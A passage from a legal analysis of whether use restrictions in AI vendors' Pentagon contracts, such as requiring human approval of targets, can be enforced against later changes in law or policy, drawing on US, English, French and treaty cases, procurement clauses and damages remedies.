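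The government can also breach a contract without owing damages. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the owner of a $10,000 government bond sued for almost $17,000 in paper money after Congress abolished the bond's promise of payment in gold and the government devalued the dollar. The Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't repudiate the promise, but it awarded nothing extra because the owner hadn't shown that receiving $10,000 caused any actual loss. An AI vendor could easily have the same trouble proving a loss if the Pentagon broke a use restriction but kept paying its bills.

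### How the critics of OpenAI's clause use *Winstar*

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* correctly explains that the new law applied to the thrifts and that the remaining question was whether the government owed damages. But it wrongly claims that the justices made it very clear that courts should presume freezing clauses invalid. It quotes Scalia's remark that governments don't ordinarily agree to limit their powers, but Scalia was describing a presumption that he concluded the thrifts had overcome. It also quotes Souter's statement that a contract about the risk of legal change doesn't take away the government's sovereignty, but that was one of his reasons for enforcing the promise.

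The article also compares OpenAI's "consistent with applicable law" to a clause that required one of the thrifts to comply with all applicable statutes. According to Souter, that clause meant the thrift had to obey the new capital rules, but didn't stop it from claiming the government had broken its contract.

The government can agree to pay for the effects of its own sovereign acts, as several older cases that Souter cites held, and it routinely does. Under a standard clause in certain federal service contracts, it pays more if the Labor Department raises the wages or benefits that contractors must provide. This weighs against the article's argument that a freezing clause would contradict the sovereign acts doctrine, which the article calls "inherent in every government contract," relying on *Conner Bros.*

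*Winstar* may help OpenAI on one point. The government argued that the documents about goodwill only described its policy at the time, much as the critics say OpenAI's dated sentence about testing only describes the 2023 directive. The Supreme Court found this implausible. Each agreement had an integration clause, which listed what made up the complete contract and included the regulators' resolutions and letters on goodwill. Glendale would also have been foolish to stake its existence on a policy that regulators could drop the next day. OpenAI's argument is weaker because its published excerpts include no integration clause like these, and a change in the Pentagon's testing rules wouldn't bankrupt the company.

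### Oil leases tied to the law of 1981

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000) may be the closest American example of a contract that freezes the applicable law and makes the government pay if it changes that law. In 1981, Mobil and Marathon paid the government $156 million for ten-year leases to look for oil off North Carolina. They still needed several official approvals before they could drill. An existing statute required the Interior Department to approve an exploration plan within 30 days if it met certain standards, including environmental ones.

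The leases were subject to two named sets of statutory provisions, the existing regulations under them, and future regulations under them that dealt with preventing waste and conserving resources. They were also subject to "all other applicable statutes and regulations." The Court held that this phrase covered only statutes and regulations that already existed, because the parties had separately identified the future rules that would apply. The companies would have spent $156 million "to buy next to nothing" if the phrase also covered all future rules.

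The Outer Banks Protection Act took effect on 18 August 1990, two days before the companies submitted their final plan. It banned approval of any such plan for at least 13 months and created a new panel to review the environmental evidence. The Interior Department wrote to North Carolina's governor that the plan met every existing requirement but the new act prohibited approval. About 18 months later, the department certified that it had enough information to consider the plan. It still said it would wait for more studies, and it never approved or rejected the plan.

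The companies sued for their money back, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8 to 1. It found that the government had promised to follow the approval process in the leases, and that it repudiated the contracts when it announced that it would follow the new act instead. The Court did not criticize the new act, and the government was free to protect the coast, but it had to return the $156 million.

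The government also argued that the new act had not harmed the companies, because they couldn't have drilled anyway. North Carolina had objected to the project under a different law, and the Secretary of Commerce had refused to override the objection. The Court replied that the companies wanted restitution, the return of what they had paid, not damages for lost profits. If a lottery operator fails to deliver a ticket, the buyer can get a refund without proving that the ticket would have won. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the government had broken the leases but thought a full refund was excessive. He would have awarded, at most, damages for the delay.

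*Mobil Oil* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. The government didn't dispute that the leases excluded most future rules, and it had dropped its sovereign acts defense by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether a law that stopped drilling off a particular state's coast was public and general.

The Court's reading of the leases also helps interpret OpenAI's contract, though probably to the company's disadvantage. The leases named the future rules that would apply, which implied that their other references meant existing rules. OpenAI's published clause gives a date for one directive, which suggests that the parties meant the undated references to "law, regulation, or Department policy" to include later changes. Restitution would also be worth less to an AI vendor than it was to Mobil, because the oil companies had paid in advance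 for an opportunity they never received, whereas the Pentagon pays the vendor.

### A dated presidential policy

An earlier case from the space program resembles a Pentagon AI contract more closely. In December 1985, NASA agreed to use its "best efforts" to launch ten satellites for Hughes Communications on the Space Shuttle. The contract tied launch scheduling to a presidential policy dated 6 August 1982. Under another article of the contract, NASA would provide its services to the extent consistent with US law and published policy, with no date specified for either.

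The shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, before NASA had launched any of the satellites. In August, President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial spacecraft. NASA made exceptions for payloads that needed the shuttle or mattered to national security or foreign policy, but none of Hughes's satellites qualified.

A trial court held that the president's order was a valid sovereign act and that the article on US law and policy made the contract subject to such changes. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993). Lexplug's *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. The United States*, a summary for law students, explains that the specific article naming a dated policy prevailed over the general one. Souter later wrote in *Winstar* that, under the *Hughes* ruling, NASA had promised to bear the cost if the policy changed, not to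 keep the policy the same. In 2001, an opinion by Judge Rader upheld an award to Hughes of $102,680,625.

NASA used the same approach with at least one other customer. The Federal Circuit's *American Satellite Company v. United States* (1993), decided the same day, involved an agreement identical in all relevant parts. The government has signed contracts in which the date of a policy had financial consequences, even if the experts consulted by Howard and Versweyveld may never have seen a freezing clause in a US government purchase.

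*Hughes* is probably OpenAI's best precedent. Like NASA's contract, OpenAI's combines a general reference to applicable law with a specific reference to a dated policy. If a court followed *Hughes*, the 2023 testing standard could remain part of the contract after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09. But NASA's contract applied its dated policy directly to the services Hughes was buying, and it is less clear whether the published sentence in OpenAI's contract imposes a duty of its own. Hughes could also prove a financial loss, because it had to pay more to launch satellites on other rockets. Even then, the award didn't get any of its satellites launched on the shuttle.

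### When performance becomes illegal

In *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. Mottley* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a promise that a later law prohibited. Erasmus and Annie Mottley were injured in a train collision in 1871 and agreed not to sue the railroad in exchange for free passes for life. The railroad kept its promise for about 35 years. In 1906, Congress required railroads to charge their published fares and banned free interstate passes, with a few exceptions that didn't cover the Mottleys. The railroad then stopped renewing their passes.

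Kentucky's courts ordered the railroad to issue the Mottleys' passes, but the Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that the agreement had been valid in 1871 and that the result might be a great hardship for the couple. But it held that private contracts couldn't limit Congress's power over interstate commerce, and that a court couldn't order a railroad to do what a statute now made a crime. The Court left open whether the Mottleys could recover the rights they had given up in return for the passes.

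*Mottley* would be relevant if Congress made it unlawful for the Pentagon to comply with a use restriction, but it has little bearing on a new law that merely permits what the contract forbids. It also differs from *Winstar*, where the government had promised to bear the risk of its own legislation and the thrifts asked for money. The railroad in *Mottley* was a private company that hadn't written the new law, and the Mottleys wanted their passes, not compensation.

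### Three changes an AI vendor might face

Suppose a vendor's contract contains a self-contained ban on using its model to attack a target that no person has approved. If the Pentagon later revises Directive 3000.09 to permit attacks without that approval, the ban still applies, and using the model for such an attack would breach the contract. The Pentagon could argue that the revision is a general act, but that wouldn't help much, because the revision doesn't prevent it from keeping its promise.

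The Pentagon would have a better argument if the vendor asked a court to stop the attacks, because the vendor would then be trying to control a military operation. A court would want unmistakable wording in the contract and might refuse even then. A claim for money would be easier to bring but might be worth very little.

In the second case, the president orders agencies to disregard any contract term that restricts lawful military use of AI. NSPM-11 doesn't go this far. Under Souter's test in *Winstar*, the order wouldn't be public and general, because its main effect would be to release the government from its own contracts. An order that named one company would be even harder to defend. The government would cite *Conner Bros.* and argue that the order served national security and covered every vendor. But the closure at Fort Benning in that case kept everyone off a site for a military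 reason and affected the builder's contract only incidentally, whereas this order would target contract terms deliberately.

Even if a court considered the order general, the government would still have to prove that the order made the contract impossible to perform. A presidential instruction to ignore a promise doesn't make the promise impossible to keep. The government would also find it hard to claim surprise if the contract was signed after 2026, because its January strategy and NSPM-11 had already made its opposition to such restrictions public. An order to terminate the contracts rather than breach them would be much safer for the government, because federal contracts normally allow it to terminate.

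In the third case, Congress forbids vendors to restrict lawful military use. A statute that applied only to new contracts would leave the existing promise in place. If the statute also voided restrictions in existing contracts, officials would have to follow it, and *Mottley* suggests that no court would order them to keep the promise. The vendor might still have a claim for damages. Souter wrote in *Winstar* that Congress can't escape liability simply by declaring a class of the government's own contracts unenforceable. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't cancel the government's insurance contracts with First World War soldiers just to save money.

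Congress could improve the government's position by barring AI companies from limiting any customer's lawful use, not only the government's. Such a law would look much more like the silk embargo in *Horowitz*, and the vendor's claim would then depend largely on whether its contract placed the risk of such a law on the government. Congress could also withdraw consent to lawsuits over these contracts. *Lynch* recognized that power too, so a vendor might have a valid claim but no US court in which to bring it.

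### England and France

English courts have done more to protect the government's freedom to act, at least in wartime. *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v. The King* (1921) involved a ship from Sweden, which was neutral in the First World War. Britain was detaining neutral ships in its ports, but its legation in Stockholm promised the owners that this ship could leave if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. Britain kept the promise on the first voyage but refused to let the ship leave after the second. The owners sold it and claimed damages.

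Mr Justice Rowlatt ruled against them. He held that the promise was only a statement of how the government intended to act, and that a government couldn't use a contract to restrict its future freedom in matters that concerned the welfare of the state. He accepted that ordinary commercial contracts bind the government. Later judges and scholars have criticized his rule as too broad. Under the related rule against fettering discretion, a public body can't promise away a power that the law gives it for the public good.

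In *Commissioners of Crown Lands v. Page* (1960), a government body had leased premises to a tenant in 1937, and the government requisitioned them in 1945. The tenant refused to pay rent, claiming that the requisition broke the lease. The Court of Appeal held that a private lease in general terms didn't promise that the government would never use its powers of requisition.

A British vendor would argue that its use restriction is a commercial term like any other limit in a software license, since the Ministry of Defence remains free to attack with other tools. The ministry would answer that it must be able to use whatever it has bought when lives are at stake, which is close to Rowlatt's reasoning. The vendor's argument seems stronger in a claim for damages than in a request for an order that would interrupt an operation. Either way, Parliament could override the restriction by statute, because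 no Parliament can bind its successors and a British court couldn't strike down the statute for breaking a contract.

French law more openly lets the government change its contracts, and it compensates the contractor. In 1910, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that because the public's needs had changed, the authorities could order a tram company near Marseille to run more trams than its contract specified. It also held that the company could claim compensation for the extra cost. France's public procurement code now similarly lets a public body change an administrative contract unilaterally, as long as the change doesn't upset the contract's overall balance. The contractor is entitled to compensation, subject to the terms of the contract.

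Under that rule, France's armed forces ministry might claim the power to remove a use restriction without the vendor's agreement. The vendor could object that removing an essential condition would create a different contract. If the ministry won, the vendor could claim its costs, perhaps including those of adapting and supporting the model in its new role. French law would therefore protect the vendor much as an economic equilibrium clause protects a mining company.

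### Selling to a foreign government

A vendor that sells AI abroad has more room to negotiate who decides disputes. An American company could ask a foreign defense ministry to accept arbitration in a neutral city under the law of a third country. The customer's parliament could then change its own contract law without changing the law that governs the contract. The 1958 New York Convention generally requires courts in its more than 170 member countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards. The vendor might still struggle to collect, since courts usually protect military and diplomatic property from creditors.

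Investment treaties are less likely to help. The United States has treaties that give its investors a right to arbitration against South Korea, Poland and Ukraine, but not against Britain, France, Germany or Japan. The vendor would also need to have made an investment in the country. In *Joy Mining v. Egypt* (2004), the tribunal dismissed a British company's claim over mining equipment it had supplied to an Egyptian state enterprise, because an ordinary sales contract was not an investment. A vendor that runs its model on servers at home and sells access to a foreign ministry could have the same problem. It would have a better case if it had built a data center in the country and stationed engineers there for several years.

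Many treaties also contain exceptions for essential security interests, and a dispute over Indian satellites shows how unpredictably tribunals can apply them. In 2005, the commercial arm of India's space agency agreed to lease satellite capacity to a company called Devas. The government ended the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defense and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and its German investor, Deutsche Telekom, brought claims under separate treaties. In 2016, a majority of the tribunal in the Mauritian shareholders' case accepted the security exception for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for taking the rest. The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case rejected the exception altogether in 2017, because India hadn't shown that canceling the deal was necessary to protect its essential security.

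An American vendor may get even less review. The US trade agreement with South Korea lets each country take any measure that it "considers necessary" for its own essential security. A footnote adds that if a country invokes this exception in an investor's case, the tribunal must find that the exception applies. South Korea's defense ministry could therefore break a use restriction, cite national security, and defeat the vendor's treaty claim without having to prove that the breach was necessary for security. An arbitration clause in the contract itself wouldn't contain this exception unless the parties wrote it in, so that clause matters more than the treaty to a vendor with a military customer.

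## How the government can end or change the contract, and what the vendor can recover

The Pentagon can often avoid a use restriction without a change in the law, because federal contracts usually let it terminate, buy less or order different work at a modest cost. If it keeps the contract but ignores the restriction, the vendor can normally claim only money and may struggle to prove that it lost any.

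### Ending a contract without fault

Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract even though the vendor has done nothing wrong. The government developed it to cancel war orders once the fighting stopped, and procurement rules now require it in most federal contracts. The standard clause for commercial products and services, which would cover most AI subscriptions, sets the compensation roughly as follows:

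Payment = contract price × share of the work done before notice + reasonable charges resulting from the termination

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year's access to a model for $12 million, and the vendor expects to spend $7.2 million providing it. If the Pentagon terminates the contract after three months, when the vendor still owes $400,000 for servers it can't cancel, the vendor receives $3 million for the three months plus the $400,000. A private customer that broke the same contract would also owe the $3.6 million profit the vendor expected from the other nine months.

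When the Pentagon terminates a contract, its license to the model ends too, so termination doesn't let it use the model without restrictions. But it can replace a vendor that insists on a restriction with one that doesn't, without paying for the first vendor's lost profits.

The main limit on the government's power to terminate for convenience is bad faith. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had signed a contract that included pest control at its housing projects. It then gave all the pest control work to its own public works department, which it had known was cheaper when it signed the contract. The Court of Claims refused to treat this as a termination for convenience. It reasoned that the government would have promised nothing if it could drop a contractor for a better price it already knew about.

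The Federal Circuit narrowed the *Torncello* rule in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site, and the company found far more asbestos than the Corps had estimated. The Corps ended the contract and invited new bids. The court upheld the termination and limited *Torncello* to cases where the government signs a contract with no intention of keeping its promises. Contractors also have to overcome a strong presumption that officials act in good faith.

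An AI vendor would rarely meet this test. If the Pentagon accepts a human-approval condition, finds it inconvenient a year later and switches to a less restrictive supplier, it has changed its mind, which *Krygoski* allows. The vendor would have a better case if emails showed that officials had planned from the start to ignore the condition and had signed only to get the model onto their networks.

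The Pentagon often doesn't need to terminate a contract to end it. Many federal contracts run for a base year followed by option years, which only the government can choose to use. If it lets an option lapse, it normally owes nothing for the later years. A deal's headline value can also overstate what the vendor will receive. Tillipman notes that Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years with a $200 million ceiling, but a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and it may order much less.

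### Changing the terms

In contracts for custom goods and services, a standard changes clause lets the contracting officer change the work by written order, without the vendor's consent. The new work must stay within the contract's general scope. If it costs more, the vendor receives a higher price, more time or both, but must keep working during any dispute over the amount. A change so large that it creates a different contract is a breach.

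Suppose a vendor is building a targeting tool for the Army, and the specifications include a screen on which an operator approves each target. The contracting officer could probably order the vendor to remove the screen. The officer would have more trouble removing a separate promise by the Army never to attack without an operator's approval, because the changes clause covers things like specifications and the time and place of the work, not promises about the customer's own conduct. A vendor therefore shouldn't rely on a product feature alone to express its restriction.

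Commercial contracts protect the vendor better because their standard clause allows changes to the terms only if both parties agree in writing. The Pentagon would therefore have to ask the vendor to drop the restriction, as it asked Anthropic.

Courts can also add a term that the parties left out. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a company had contracted to build 2,000 homes at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The Army closed the base and canceled the project, and the company claimed the profit it had expected. The contract had no termination-for-convenience clause, but procurement regulations required one. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract, so the company could not recover those profits.

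Under the *Christian* doctrine, courts read a missing clause into a government contract if a regulation makes the clause mandatory and it reflects a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. If the Pentagon put an "any lawful use" clause into its procurement regulation, it could argue that the clause applied to every later contract, even if the contracting officer had agreed to leave it out. The argument shouldn't work for earlier contracts, since courts look at the rules in force when the parties made the contract.

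An internal instruction like the January strategy is a weaker basis for the doctrine than a published regulation. But procurement rules have become easier to change because agencies now often use class deviations, which depart from the published regulation for a whole group of contracts and can take effect before public comment. A Department of Commerce procurement memo (2025) records guidance that agencies should use class deviations to adopt the government's overhauled procurement text within 30 days of its release. The General Services Administration (GSA) later used deviations to carry out a March 2026 executive order on contractors' diversity programs. It is uncertain whether a court would give a class deviation the same force as the regulation in *Christian*.

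The Pentagon already turns presidential policy into contract terms. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a 20 October memo that gave contracting staff template language for enforcing President Trump's order against "woke AI." Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording. The Pentagon could distribute language on permitted uses in the same way.

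### Other transaction agreements

The best-known AI deals of 2025 were other transaction agreements rather than ordinary procurement contracts. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research, prototypes and some follow-on production, partly to attract companies that don't normally sell to the government. The main procurement regulation doesn't apply to them, and neither does the Contract Disputes Act, which sets out how contractors bring claims. OpenAI hasn't said what kind of agreement its February 2026 terms belong to, but the Pentagon announced the company's 2025 deal as a prototype agreement of this type, and the terms may have amended that deal.

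| Question | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government end it for convenience? | Yes, under a standard clause | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Can the government change the work alone? | Often, but not under the standard commercial clause | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Can a court read in a missing clause? | Yes, under the *Christian* doctrine | Probably not, because the regulation doesn't apply |
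| Who decides disputes? | The contracting officer first, then a board or the Court of Federal Claims | Whatever process the parties negotiated, and perhaps the Court of Federal Claims |

A vendor with bargaining power could use such an agreement to refuse to allow termination for convenience or to require six months' notice. It could also specify what happens if the Pentagon wants to change the restriction. The Pentagon can bargain too, and will usually want a right to leave. If the parties forget to cover a point, the vendor can't count on the protections of the standard rules. As Tillipman puts it, the vendor has only the dispute process, termination rights and remedies that it negotiated.

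The vendor may also have to negotiate the restriction a second time. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can award the same vendor a production deal without a new competition, using either an ordinary contract or an "other transaction" agreement. Unless the first agreement requires the production deal to keep the restriction, the Pentagon can ask for different terms.

### The General Services Administration's clause

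GSA runs catalog contracts that agencies across the government, including the Pentagon, can order from. In March 2026 it proposed a clause that would have overridden most use restrictions in its AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required vendors to grant an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies," although the vendor wouldn't have had to retrain its model. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), this would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate when a model answers a request.

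The March draft let a vendor and an agency agree to revise the license in an individual order, so a vendor could have kept a restriction if the agency wanted its product enough.

GSA narrowed the license in June after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that the revised license no longer extended to every lawful purpose. It was still irrevocable, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes wording that made it "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. An agency that contracted for a model to summarize benefits claims could no longer argue that its license covered all other lawful tasks.

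GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October, but that contracting officers could use it immediately and could also choose to change existing contracts. Changing the terms of a contract that has the standard commercial clause still requires the vendor's agreement. Will describes the changes since June without mentioning a return to the "any lawful" license, so the narrower license probably remains.

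The final clause still favors the government. An agency may suspend its use of a model "at any time," whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. If the agency terminates for cause, the vendor may owe the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the order. The clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content." In *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026) that the final text was much better than the drafts but left officials a little room to pressure vendors.

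For a use restriction, the most important provision may be the order of precedence. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. A ban that appears only in a vendor's online usage policy is therefore at risk. It would be safer to write the ban into the order's scope of work, which also defines the license, at least under the June wording.

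GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog contracts on 6 November. Amending one of these contracts formally requires the contractor's agreement, but the contractor may have limited choice. In April, when GSA was planning an earlier rollout, Bradley (2026) warned that existing contractors would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts.

### The order to end contracts

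Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads, "to the maximum extent permissible by law," to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The termination may be for convenience or for default, which means the vendor's failure to perform. *Harden It or Ship It?*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, describes this as turning broad policy language into a potentially serious contracting remedy.

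The order is widely understood as a response to Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets it as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Breaking Defense describes it more broadly, as applying to any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

The memorandum's text is narrower than both readings, though both may capture what the administration intended. Its policy section says no company should have the capability to prevent the use of a system the military depends on, or to disable or degrade it. The section doesn't mention contractual use restrictions, and a vendor that has only a written promise from the Pentagon lacks that capability. Officials could answer that withdrawing the model to enforce the promise would prevent the military from using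 it. They might also call the restriction an "unnecessary barrier" to deployment, which the policy section tells agencies to eliminate. Even then, one refusal to sign an amendment is hard to describe as a repeated pattern.

The words "permissible by law" matter most for default terminations, which leave the vendor without its usual compensation and can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), the Navy, under pressure from a Senate subcommittee, terminated a contract for caps. The Court of Claims held the default termination invalid because the contracting officer hadn't made an independent decision about the contractor's performance. A vendor that has delivered what it promised could make a similar argument if the White House ordered a default termination. Winning would have limited value, because the standard clauses convert a wrongful default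 termination into one for convenience.

Section 3(b) also covers contracts in which an offending company is a subcontractor. If a large contractor builds a restricted model into its own software, its contract with the Pentagon is at risk too, which gives it a good reason to choose another model. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, but they must personally report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Breaking Defense gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the NSA was using when the president signed the memorandum.

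### Why a court would normally award money

A private company that breaks a software license may face an injunction, a court order to stop. But a company can sue the government only where Congress has consented. In contract cases, the Tucker Act of 1887 gives that consent mainly for money claims in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. That court generally can't order an agency to perform a contract or to stop breaking one, so a vendor normally can't get an order to resume performance like the one against Libya in the Texaco arbitration.

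Ordinary federal courts can issue orders against agencies that act unlawfully, but they usually decline if the case is really about a contract. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a company sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The federal appeals court in Washington let the case proceed because the company relied on its property rights and a secrecy statute, which existed independently of its contract. A human-approval condition exists only because the Pentagon promised it, so a vendor would find it hard to base its case on rights outside the contract. The Supreme Court relied on the same limit on ordinary federal courts in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), when it paused an order that had restored teacher-training grants.

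A vendor might turn to copyright law instead, because the owner of software can sometimes treat use outside a license as infringement. This is much less useful against the government, because under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 the owner's only remedy for government infringement of a patent or copyright is a claim for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects a contractor whose infringing work is done for the government with the government's authorization and consent. The vendor may also have no copyright claim if the model runs on its own servers, since a customer that only sends requests to the model doesn't copy it.

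*Bitmanagement Software v. United States* shows how little such a claim can be worth. The Navy installed the company's 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021, the Federal Circuit held that the company had implicitly permitted the copying, but only if the Navy used a tracking program to limit how many people ran the software at once. The Navy hadn't met that condition. The company claimed about $86 million, but the trial court awarded $154,400, based on the price the two sides would have agreed on for the Navy's actual use. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in 2025.

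A vendor that supplies its model through another company can sue that company. Tillipman points out that Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software, and that the relevant restrictions may be in the agreement between the developer and the integrator. Sovereign immunity wouldn't protect the integrator from an injunction for breach of contract. A judge would still weigh the effect on military operations, and might refuse an injunction that would interrupt them.

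### Performing while the dispute continues

The Contract Disputes Act sets a slow process for ordinary contracts. The vendor first submits a claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide or, for a claim above $100,000, to tell the vendor when a decision will come. The vendor can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Tillipman expects any ruling to come months or years after the disputed use.

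The vendor usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending. The standard disputes clause requires this for claims "arising under" the contract, such as a disagreement over the price of extra work. A serious breach by the government may not be covered, and may excuse the vendor from continuing. But when continued performance is vital to national security, the Pentagon can use a broader version of the clause that also covers claims "relating to" the contract. That version would suit a model on classified networks. The vendor would then probably have to keep supplying the model even while claiming that the Pentagon broke the restriction.

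A vendor that stops performing too soon takes a large risk. If a court later decides that the Pentagon hadn't breached the contract, or that the breach was too minor to excuse the vendor, the Pentagon can terminate for default and charge the vendor for a replacement. GSA's rules on commercial software licenses have been stricter. They forbid a licensor to suspend an agency's rights on its own initiative, unless the contract allows it, and require the licensor to keep performing while it pursues its claim.

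### What an ignored safety condition is worth

Contract damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The equilibrium formula for mining contracts makes a similar comparison. Suppose the Pentagon pays for a model by usage, and the contract requires a person to approve every target. The Pentagon starts skipping approvals, and its use of the model rises by 5%.

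| | Pentagon keeps the condition | Pentagon ignores the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue per year | $10.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Vendor's costs per year | $6.0 million | $6.3 million |
| Vendor's profit per year | $4.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Present value over three years at 10% | $9.9 million | $10.4 million |

The breach leaves the vendor about $500,000 better off. Under a flat fee, its revenue would be the same in both columns. A court could still find that the Pentagon had broken its promise but might award only a nominal sum, such as a dollar.

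The vendor could also claim other losses, such as the cost of investigating the breach, which is fairly easy to document. It might claim losses from employees resigning or from a hospital chain canceling a $2 million contract after reading about the attacks. Courts are skeptical of claims for lost profits from other customers, because the vendor must show that the breach caused the losses, that the government could foresee them when it signed, and that the amount is reasonably certain. The contract could help show foreseeability by stating that the vendor's other business depends on the restriction.

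The vendor's loss could also be measured by what the Pentagon would have paid for permission. If the vendor sells the restricted model for $10 million and an unrestricted version for $14 million, its loss is arguably $4 million. A vendor that refuses to sell an unrestricted version at any price has no such figure, so it may have the least evidence of its loss even though it objects most strongly.

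The sums at stake may also be tiny. Anthropic's deal with GSA offered Claude to agencies for $1 per user until 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). At that price, the total fee for 10,000 users is $10,000.

The government has faced the same problem as a plaintiff. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the agency review his contract required. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court said the harm from such a breach generally couldn't be quantified and called nominal damages "a hollow alternative." It made Snepp hand over his profits from the book. An AI vendor could cite the Court's reasoning on damages, but the remedy wouldn't help, because the military doesn't earn a profit from an attack. The Court also relied on the special trust the CIA had placed in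 Snepp.

### Agreed damages

The parties could avoid the calculation by setting the damages in advance. US courts enforce an agreed sum if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving a loss, but not if it is a penalty. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government tried to collect an agreed sum from a dried-egg supplier that had missed an inspection deadline but had the eggs ready in time for shipment. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sum because missing the deadline couldn't have caused the government any loss.

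An AI vendor's losses are hard to prove, which is a strong argument for agreed damages in its contract. But the Pentagon could cite *Priebe* and argue that the vendor loses nothing when an attack goes ahead without approval. The most serious harm falls on other people, and the vendor can't easily describe compensation for their deaths as an estimate of its own damage. Tying the sum to the vendor's costs from investigation, lost customers and staff turnover would be safer.

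Agreed damages deter a breach only if the vendor is likely to find out about it. If the sum is $20 million and the Pentagon thinks the vendor has a 5% chance of discovering and proving a secret breach, the expected cost is $1 million. Secrecy can also defeat a claim after the vendor learns of the breach. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies disputed the Navy's termination of a stealth aircraft contract, but the courts couldn't examine one of their main defenses without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began, so neither could collect the money it wanted.

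The Pentagon's own budget may not bear the cost either. A Treasury account called the Judgment Fund pays most court judgments against the government. The Contract Disputes Act requires the agency to reimburse the fund but doesn't cover other transaction agreements. If a vendor with such an agreement won its agreed $20 million, the Treasury would probably pay and the Pentagon might lose nothing. The contract could avoid this problem with a price term that requires the Pentagon to buy a more expensive license before using the model without human approval, but the vendor would then be selling permission for something it had wanted to prevent.

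### Leaving the contract or asking for a ruling

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The threat of termination gives the Pentagon more reason to comply than a claim for a dollar in damages, especially if replacing the model would take months. But Tillipman points out that termination withdraws the whole system, and only after the forbidden use has happened. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

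A narrower right would be easier to use. The contract could let the vendor suspend one application, while unrelated work continues, after giving written notice and a short period for the Pentagon to respond. The contract would have to state that this right applies despite the vendor's duty to keep working during disputes. The Pentagon would resist and could cite NSPM-11. A vendor that could accept slower protection might instead negotiate a right not to renew, which would at least limit how long a breach could continue.

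A declaratory judgment states what a contract means without ordering anyone to pay. Under an ordinary procurement contract, a vendor can ask the contracting officer to interpret a disputed term and then take the answer to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit confirmed that the Court of Federal Claims could decide whether a contractor had to perform an option the government claimed to have exercised, even though the contractor sought no money. Judges may decline to rule if the dispute isn't yet concrete or if a later award of damages would be an adequate remedy. On the second point, it would help the vendor that its damages are nearly impossible to prove.

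If OpenAI had an ordinary contract, it could use this procedure to ask whether "Department policy" means the policy of February 2026 or the policy in force when the military uses the model. A favorable ruling would settle the meaning before a breach, and officials who ignored it would have trouble claiming an honest misunderstanding. Under an other transaction agreement, the court probably couldn't give such a ruling on its own, so the parties would have to include a way to get one in the agreement, perhaps by naming a cleared expert to interpret disputed terms within 30 days.

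## Renegotiation under political pressure

Governments often change a contract by getting the company to agree to new terms. If the company signs, the change is valid, and neither side has to argue about sovereign acts or damages. Whether it signs depends largely on what it would lose by refusing.

### The obsolescing bargain

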